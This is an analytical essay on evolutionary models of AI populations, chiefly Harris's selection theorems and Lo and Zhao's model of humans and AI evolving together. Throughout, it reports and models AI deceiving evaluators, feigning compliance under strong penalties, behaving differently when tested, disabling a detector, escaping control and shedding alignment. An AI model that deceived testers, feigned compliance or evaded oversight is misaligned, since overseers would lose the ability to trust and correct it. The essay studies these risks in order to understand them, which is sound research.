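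To see why, suppose that η is 10 percent and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Some program must have a fitness above 1.9, and its locked copies will multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Locked programs with lower fitness multiply more slowly. So do unlocked programs, even if their fitness is close to 2, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked, which leaves at most 1.8 unlocked successors each. Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same reasoning works for any value below 2.

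Under a weaker condition, which Harris calls "eta-preservation", every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor per generation is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η at 10 percent, that minimum is 0.2 in this example, so the population could shrink by 80 percent per generation. Its mean fitness could also go up and down forever.

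Without the upper limit, a series of ever greater breakthroughs could keep outnumbering the locked copies. Suppose that 10 percent of each breakthrough's successors are locked copies, 10 percent are the next breakthrough and 80 percent don't work. If each breakthrough is fit enough to outnumber everything before it, mean fitness grows without limit, even though at any time about 80 percent of the programs don't work.

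Even when both conditions hold, "highest reachable" covers only designs that some line of AIs would eventually propose, and the theorem gives no timescale. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares speeds in a different model and finds that, if learning is fast enough, populations adapt faster when they pass on what they have learned than when they rely on selection alone, and faster still when agents also search for improvements. Harris's theorem also requires each locked copy to keep the same fitness forever, but a program that fills in this year's tax forms very well may be much less useful after the law changes.

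### When fitness and human benefit differ

The AIs that receive the most computing resources may not be the ones that do people the most good. Harris allows for this by treating a program's benefit to people as partly random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If this average changes smoothly with fitness and stays within fixed limits, the expected benefit settles at the average for programs of the highest reachable fitness.

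That may be well below the best possible. For example, a companion app might get more computing resources the longer people talk to it. Users might benefit most from half an hour a day, but selection would still favour versions that kept them talking for five hours.

If there is no limit to the harm that one program can do, even a population of almost entirely good programs may not be safe. For example, if one program in a billion did a trillion times as much harm as an ordinary program does good, the total harm would outweigh the total good by about a thousand to one.

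### Why selection can favour deception

Harris also considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. He assumes that an AI can have any amount of either, and that being deceptive doesn't affect how well it designs capable successors. He proves that, with eta-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values.

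The table gives an example with four equally common types that copy themselves exactly. Capability adds 1 or 2 to fitness, and deception adds 0.5.

| Type | Fitness | Share at the start | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and deceptive | 2.5 | 25% | 89.8% |
| Capable and honest | 2 | 25% | 9.6% |
| Less capable and deceptive | 1.5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Less capable and honest | 1 | 25% | 0.01% |

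Almost all of these AIs are now capable, so people would have good reason to be pleased with them. But the share that deceives people has risen from 50 to about 90 percent.

This result depends on deception having no downside. If the effort of deceiving people reduced a capable AI's contribution from capability to 1.4, its total fitness would be 1.9 and the capable, honest type would win. The honest type would also win if testers caught and discarded enough of the deceptive AIs. Harris has therefore shown that selecting for capability won't get rid of deception as long as deception also increases fitness, but not that AIs will become deceptive.

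There is some evidence that deception can be advantageous. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. The client, also a language model, saw only the bidders' claims, not their actual abilities. Even without being told they could deceive the client, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-round sessions.

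Some models could then revise their strategies. When it had permission to deceive, Qwen3-Max went from winning 12 percent of contracts to 56 percent, and it also made more false claims. The agents revised their strategies only once and had no successors, so Ying and colleagues overstate the result when they call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) followed simulated AIs over many generations. Each AI had a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. AIs with higher scores had more successors. Eicher counted a belief as deceptive if it scored well but was harmful, whether or not anything intended to deceive.

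When test scores had no relation to true value, about 25 percent of the available beliefs were deceptive, and selection raised their share to about 35 percent. When scores matched value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. Selecting more strongly for high scores made little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs. In a more complex version, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators became more accurate, the tests kept changing and the AIs could mutate.

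### Whether objective tests would help

Harris provisionally advises allocating computing resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. For example, an AI's charm would not affect the result of a program that checks whether a proof is valid. He accepts that AIs might still exploit flaws in an objective test, and claims only that such a test could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators.

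That gain is smaller than it sounds. Ofria's speed test in Avida involved no human judgement, but programs still evolved to behave differently when tested. An automatic detector also gave a perfect score to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that had disabled it. Both results would have misled anyone who trusted them, even though neither program's behaviour was aimed at fooling a person. The numbers in the table would be the same if "deceptive" meant "good at cheating on an automatic test".

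Objective tests also leave out much of what people want from AI. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list more easily than whether an AI gave good advice to someone whose father has just died. If only measurable tasks counted, selection would not favor AIs that give better advice of this kind, and the advice might get worse, just as unused knowledge decayed in Hintze's language models. Objective tests are therefore most useful in areas such as mathematics and some kinds of programming, where a computer can check most of what matters.

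### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances or change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to people. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 already did some of these things. In Harris's model, people don't respond to the AIs' behaviour, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model selection works partly through people's decisions to help AIs that have benefited them.

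The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of earlier ones. Developers already do both, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents that modify themselves by comparing how different lineages handled the same task. In Harris's model, a lineage's inventions disappear when it dies out, unless another lineage invents them independently. If lineages can borrow from each other, a failing one might recover from a bad step by copying a competitor. Useful safety features and effective methods of deceiving testers could both spread this way.

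The model assumes that people control computing resources, so in Boudry and Friederich's terms all of its AIs are domesticated. Harris describes this control as current rather than permanent. His theorems don't depend on who allocates the resources, so they would still apply if AIs began obtaining their own computers. The fittest programs would then be the ones best at getting and keeping computers, whether or not people wanted them to have any.

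## Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together

Lo and Zhao let both people and AIs change, whereas in Harris's model only the AIs change from one generation to the next. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which they completed in November 2026, the behaviour of AIs affects how fast the human population grows, and the behaviour of people affects which AIs multiply. The model also lets people give AIs incentives, a feature Tyler Cowen asked for on Marginal Revolution.

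Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AIs that help people, even if helping takes resources that the AIs could have used to multiply. But selection often favours only a little help, and it may stop favouring any as AIs become more numerous or better at looking after themselves. In some versions of the model, the human population then shrinks towards zero. That result also depends on Lo and Zhao's unproven assumption that AIs harm people whenever they aren't helping them.

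### Helping people as insurance

The individuals in the model are AI "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one round of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either self-directed, using all its resources to produce more instances, or aligned, spending a share c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" describes only this behaviour, not the AI's goals.

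For this reason, an aligned instance leaves fewer successors in a normal generation. But each generation also has a probability p of a failure that affects the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights that all its instances share. Ordinary software can fail this way too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

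After a shared failure, an instance leaves successors only if it is restored. People try to restore the instances that helped them, but they make mistakes. They restore an aligned instance with probability s, which Lo and Zhao call the accuracy of targeting, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they never make a mistake, and if it is 1/2, they do no better than chance. The lineage may also be able to restore some instances by itself.

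In the table's example, helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, and people's targeting is 95 percent accurate. The lineage can't restore itself, and each instance that people restore leaves one successor. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors.

| Lineage of 100 instances | Size after a normal generation | Size after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 150 | 5 |
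| 15 aligned, 85 self-directed | about 148 | about 19 |
| All aligned | 135 | 95 |

If a shared failure occurs in one generation out of 50, the mixed lineage ends those 50 generations about 1.8 times as large as the self-directed one. The wholly aligned lineage ends up only about a ninth as large as the self-directed one, because it gave up far more growth than it needed to for protection against such failures.

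### Why selection can favour a mixture

The mixed lineage wins because growth multiplies, which is also why a steady line can overtake a fluctuating one in Harris's model. Over many generations, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth grows the most, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the growth factors.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) illustrates this with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. On the 75 percent of days that are sunny, each nest in the valley produces three offspring and each nest on the plateau produces none. On rainy days, the valley floods and the results are reversed. An animal has the best chance of offspring if it always chooses the valley.

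In their simulation, a population of animals that always chose the valley grew from 10 to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, then died out when it rained. A population in which each animal chose the valley with a probability of 75 percent had only about 31,000 members by then, but it reached 174 million by generation 25.

The mixture does best only because all the nests share the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, some valley nests would succeed in every generation, and always choosing the valley would be best. Likewise, if 2 percent of AI instances failed independently in each generation, the self-directed lineage in the table would grow by an average factor of about 1.47 and the aligned one by about 1.34, so selection would favour no help at all.

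A second condition is that instances of the same lineage behave differently. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies of an agent that must either finish a task or obey a rule. Finishing the task is rewarded in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20, and copies that get no reward leave no successors. The lineage grows fastest if 80 percent of its copies do the task, even though an average copy then earns a reward only 68 percent of the time. If all the copies in a generation acted alike, the lineage would die out the first time they chose wrongly.

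Lo and Zhao examine this case in an appendix and find that selection favours either full alignment or none. With the numbers in the table and a 2 percent chance of a shared failure, selection favours no alignment unless people target with more than 99.4 percent accuracy. This case matters because copies of one model have the same weights and tend to act alike. But different users give them different tasks, so real lineages probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

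### How much help selection favours

Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned. Let m be the number of successors that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation, h_H the number that an instance gains after a failure if people restore it, and h_A the number that it gains from the lineage's own efforts. Finally, let r = 2s − 1, which is the difference between an aligned instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's. The average log growth of the lineage is

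(1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)] + p ln[h_H(1 − s + rf) + h_A].

Raising f lowers the first term and raises the second. Growth is highest where a small increase in f would cost exactly as much as it gained, which happens at

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

Selection favours no alignment if this value is below 0 and full alignment if it is above 1. The formula doesn't contain m, so how fast AIs multiply in normal times doesn't affect the result.

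The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes little effort. The next term accounts for people sometimes restoring self-directed instances by mistake, which gives those instances some insurance without their helping. The last term accounts for a lineage needing people less if it can restore itself.

Suppose again that p is 0.02, c is 0.1 and s is 0.95. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours an aligned share of about 15 percent. If its own capacity for restoration is a tenth of what people provide, the share is about 4 percent. Above about 13 percent of what people provide, the share falls to zero. Selection can therefore stop favouring alignment while AI still depends on people for most of its restoration.

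Better targeting can't make up for this indefinitely. Even if people never made a targeting mistake, the aligned share couldn't exceed p/c, which is 20 percent here, and would fall to zero once the AI's capacity to restore itself reached about 20 percent of people's. Dependence can't make up for poor targeting either. Even if the AI had no capacity to restore itself, people would have to target with more than about 86 percent accuracy for selection to favour any help.

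These thresholds follow mathematically from the assumptions, but the numbers used in them are illustrative. Nobody has a record of shared AI failures from which to estimate p, and s may be lower than expected because, after a failure, a company will probably restart the systems that earn it the most money, whether or not they benefit people.

### When rewards cover the cost

People can also reward AIs in normal generations, for example with money, data or chips. Let B be the size of the reward as a share of what a self-directed instance normally produces. People make the same mistakes as before, so on average an aligned instance receives rB more than a self-directed one. Selection favours full alignment if

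rB ≥ c.

This is Hamilton's rule with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. In the example, a reward of about 11 percent is enough to make up for what an aligned instance loses by helping in normal times. The instance still benefits from helping after a failure, so it never does worse overall. Even a 5 percent reward raises the aligned share from about 15 to about 31 percent.

Rewards seem to work much better than rescue, partly because they don't depend on rare disasters. But the model doesn't reduce human growth to account for the rewards, and it assumes that people can recognise real help about as well in normal times as after a failure.

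### How the protection can fail

An AI lineage could invest in its own recovery, such as by keeping spare copies on other servers. In the example, each unit of resources that an AI spends on helping people gives it nine units of extra restoration after a failure (r × h_H/c, with h_H equal to 1). If each unit spent on its own recovery gave it more than nine, selection would favour switching completely from helping people to self-recovery. A lineage that got ten units would spend about 1.5 percent of its resources on backups and nothing on people. Before the switch, it would have spent about the same amount on helping them.

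AI is still far from being able to repair its own power stations or make its own chips, but recovering from a software fault may require much less.

Alignment can also disappear without any improvement in the technology if AIs become too numerous for people to look after. For example, if a lineage's own capacity is 2 percent of what people provide for each instance, that ratio supports an aligned share of about 12 percent. If the number of instances then grows tenfold while total human help stays the same, each instance gets a tenth as much help. The lineage's own capacity is now 20 percent of what people provide for each instance, and alignment disappears.

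Lo and Zhao prove that this loss is permanent if AIs can keep multiplying without any human help. If they can't, failures keep reducing their numbers, and in one simulation of this case, alignment came back after each population crash. Lo and Zhao also assume that help for one AI leaves less for the others. That is true of a technician replacing chips, but one software patch can repair a million copies.

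People might also stop telling aligned and self-directed AIs apart, since doing so takes effort. To study this, Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target their help at aligned AIs and those who restore AIs at random. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AIs, those who target spend effort that the others don't, so they have fewer children and gradually disappear. Economists call this the free-rider problem. In the example, if the people who target are 95 percent accurate, they must make up about 79 percent of the population for selection to favour any alignment.

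If those who target get some of the benefit themselves, the outcome can depend on how many of them there are at the start. If there are more than a critical number, they cause AIs to become more aligned, which makes targeting more worthwhile, so it spreads. Otherwise, targeting dies out.

This is the least realistic part of the model, because people don't inherit their way of dealing with AI as they inherit eye colour. A government could tax everyone to pay for an agency that tests AIs, as many governments already do for medicines. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions. Free riding is still a problem, since a country or company may hope that others will pay for the testing, but it would affect budgets and treaties long before it affected birth rates.

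### Why some help may be too little

Even if selection favours some alignment, people may need more. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ is the rate at which people would multiply without AI, and it is always positive. β₊ is the benefit from aligned AI activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed AI activity. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person.

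For example, suppose that γ is 0.2, β₊ and β₋ are both 1, and 15 percent of AI activity is aligned. The expression in brackets is then 0.15 − 0.85, or −0.7. The human population grows while AI is scarce and Λ is below about 0.29, but shrinks when Λ is above that, even though the AIs' behavior hasn't changed. A long period of peaceful growth alongside AI would therefore not show that the arrangement could last.

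The aligned share that people need in the long run is

(β₋ − γ/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋),

where Λ_max is the highest value that Λ can reach. If Λ can rise without limit, people need half of AI activity to be aligned in this example. Restoration alone could never achieve this, because even perfect targeting supports only 20 percent. If Λ can't rise above 0.25, a share of 10 percent is enough and people survive. They would still need AI's own capacity for restoration to stay below about 4 percent of theirs, whereas selection favours at least some alignment up to about 13 percent.

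Lo and Zhao prove that if AIs can outgrow people without any human help, both populations grow forever when the share that selection favours is above the required share. If it is below, the human population falls towards zero. Growth can continue forever in the model because it leaves out limits on land and energy.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the cost of helping, the frequency of failures, the accuracy of targeting and the required share. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 percent of them. Widening or shifting the range of any one quantity in people's favour raised that figure to between 5.5 and 20.1 percent, and doing so for all four raised it to 99.7 percent. With the original ranges, adding a reward of 20 percent raised the figure from 2.4 to 36.4 percent.

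The 2.4 percent shows that success in the model needs several things to go well together. It isn't an estimate of humanity's chances, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges as illustrations and had no data to derive them from. The original draws were also generous in assuming that AI couldn't restore itself at all.

### The assumption that self-directed AI harms people

The model's results about human decline depend entirely on self-directed AIs doing harm. If they did none (β₋ = 0), the human population would always grow at least as fast as it would without AI, even if no AI helped anyone. The results about the level of alignment that selection favours hold whether or not self-directed AIs do harm.

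Lo and Zhao simply assume that β₋ is positive. They define a self-directed instance as one that spends all its resources on replication, but that definition doesn't imply that it hurts people. It might hurt them by taking land, electricity or jobs, as Hendrycks expects. But the assumption fits awkwardly with another part of the model, in which AIs get their resources partly by earning revenue. An AI that sold people good translations and spent all its profit on more computers would count as self-directed, yet its customers would presumably be better off.

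It would be easier to argue that AIs would harm people if AIs no longer had human customers and competed with people for the same energy, but AIs aren't that independent yet. Even then, one would have to show that the harm outweighed both the benefits from aligned AIs and people's own capacity to grow, and that people couldn't reduce it, for example by setting aside land that AIs couldn't use. Lo and Zhao fairly describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts".

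### AIs that depend completely on people

The outcome is different if AI can't restore itself at all. If harmful AIs shrink the human population, fewer people are left to restore them after the next failure. The AI population then collapses, the harm falls and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population can't settle towards zero, provided that Λ is bounded and that people's capacity to restore AIs disappears as their numbers do. This holds even if the AIs never become aligned enough to let people flourish.

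The theorem protects humanity less than it seems to, because it allows the human population to fall very low, any number of times, as long as it eventually recovers. Even a collapse that left a million survivors would be the worst disaster in history. The model also treats population as a continuous quantity, so a population could grow back into billions from a thousandth of a person, when real people would already have died out.

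If AI can restore itself well enough to keep growing alone, the same connection between the two populations can harm people. A shrinking human population provides less help, so selection favours less alignment, and people decline further. A growing human population has the opposite effect. In 1,000 simulations that began in the same state, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations 52 percent of the time. The runs differed only in when the shared failures happened. In one run with five failures during the first human generation, people flourished. In another with only one failure in that period, AI multiplied so quickly that people died out before alignment had risen enough.

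### An answer to Butler

Restoration is close to what Samuel Butler had in mind when he predicted that machines would treat us kindly. In his 1863 letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, he wrote that machines would need people for "setting them right when they are sick". His novel *Erewhon*, published nine years later, calls this "restoring them to health".

Lo and Zhao answer that if people restored AIs at random, selection would favour AIs that didn't help people, however much the AIs depended on them. An aligned lineage would use its own resources to help people, but its competitors would share any benefit it got in return. Even if its public health work kept more engineers alive, those engineers would repair the competitors too.

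In his comparison with animals, Butler argued that people depend on them and generally treat them well. But an egg farmer's dependence on hens doesn't by itself make it profitable to treat them well, though customers and laws can. Caged hens lay eggs just as free-roaming hens do, and hens can't choose to supply only the kinder farmer.

The model supports Butler in two cases. If people direct their help accurately enough, AI's dependence on them can favour kindness. And if AI depends on people completely, it can't permanently reduce their numbers towards zero, even if it never becomes kind.

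### How strong penalties can favour pretence

People currently decide which AIs to deploy and copy, so they could also punish self-directed behaviour directly. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes a share of an AI's successors. Four types of AI compete:

- self-directed AIs, which ignore the rules and risk the penalty
- compliant AIs, which really help people at a cost of 10 percent of their successors
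- AIs that only appear to comply, which costs them 15 percent
- AIs that escape and multiply where people can't control them, which costs 20 percent

Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the self-directed and compliant AIs. This version has no shared failures or rewards. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, as a percentage of the number a self-directed AI would leave if nobody punished it.

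| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears to comply | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty for disobedience is between about 12 and 56 percent. AIs still gain by disobeying if the penalty is weaker than that. If it is stronger, AIs that only pretend to comply have the advantage, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant AIs by mistake but never punish those that specialise in appearing compliant.

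The upper limit exists because evaluators make mistakes. If they misjudged only 5 percent of AIs, compliance would be the better strategy at any penalty above about 11 percent, even one that removed all of an AI's successors. The result also depends on pretence being a greater burden to an AI than real help. If the burden of pretending were only 8 percent, no penalty could make honesty the better strategy. This is a reason to improve the tests, since a good test reduces mistakes and makes pretence more burdensome.

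People might also lose the ability to impose penalties. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who stay able to manage without AI have 30 percent fewer children, and that people who rely on AI leave no children if it fails. If such failures happened in 6 percent of human generations, selection would keep only 20 percent of people independent. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50 percent, this one could impose only 10 percent, which is too weak to make compliance worthwhile in the example above. More reliable AI would leave fewer people independent. The effect on birth rates is far-fetched, but people do stop practising skills they seldom need.

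### What happens when control ends

Penalties that work may have only a temporary effect. Once people no longer control which AIs multiply, selection moves the population towards the level of alignment that the remaining rewards and restoration can sustain. Suppose that helping people reduces an AI's reproduction by 5 percent, people help all AIs equally, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs would then fall to about 8 percent of its initial value after one human generation.

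The change can also be so slow that anyone who checked on the AIs after a decade or two would think the problem was solved. In simulations with accurate but imperfect targeting, Lo and Zhao first used penalties and rewards to make the AI population highly aligned, then removed both. With 50 AI generations to each human one, an average of at least 87 percent of AI activity was aligned during the first human generation after control ended. The share eventually fell toward 48, 20 or 38 percent, depending on the conditions. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to those levels.

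This slowness also weakens some of the other results, because when Lo and Zhao study how the two populations change together, they generally assume that AIs reach the favoured share at once. Their companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* proves that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is rare at first. AIs that learn and pass on their learning don't have this limitation, so how fast they adapt may depend more on training than on selection.

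In the model by Brennan and colleagues, agents learn from human rewards when to finish a task and when to obey a rule instead. If developers then train them in a setting where only finishing the task earns a reward, the agents gradually unlearn the rule. This takes more training the longer the agents have learned from people, and less if they forget their earlier experience. They may start breaking the rule occasionally well before they have fully unlearned it.
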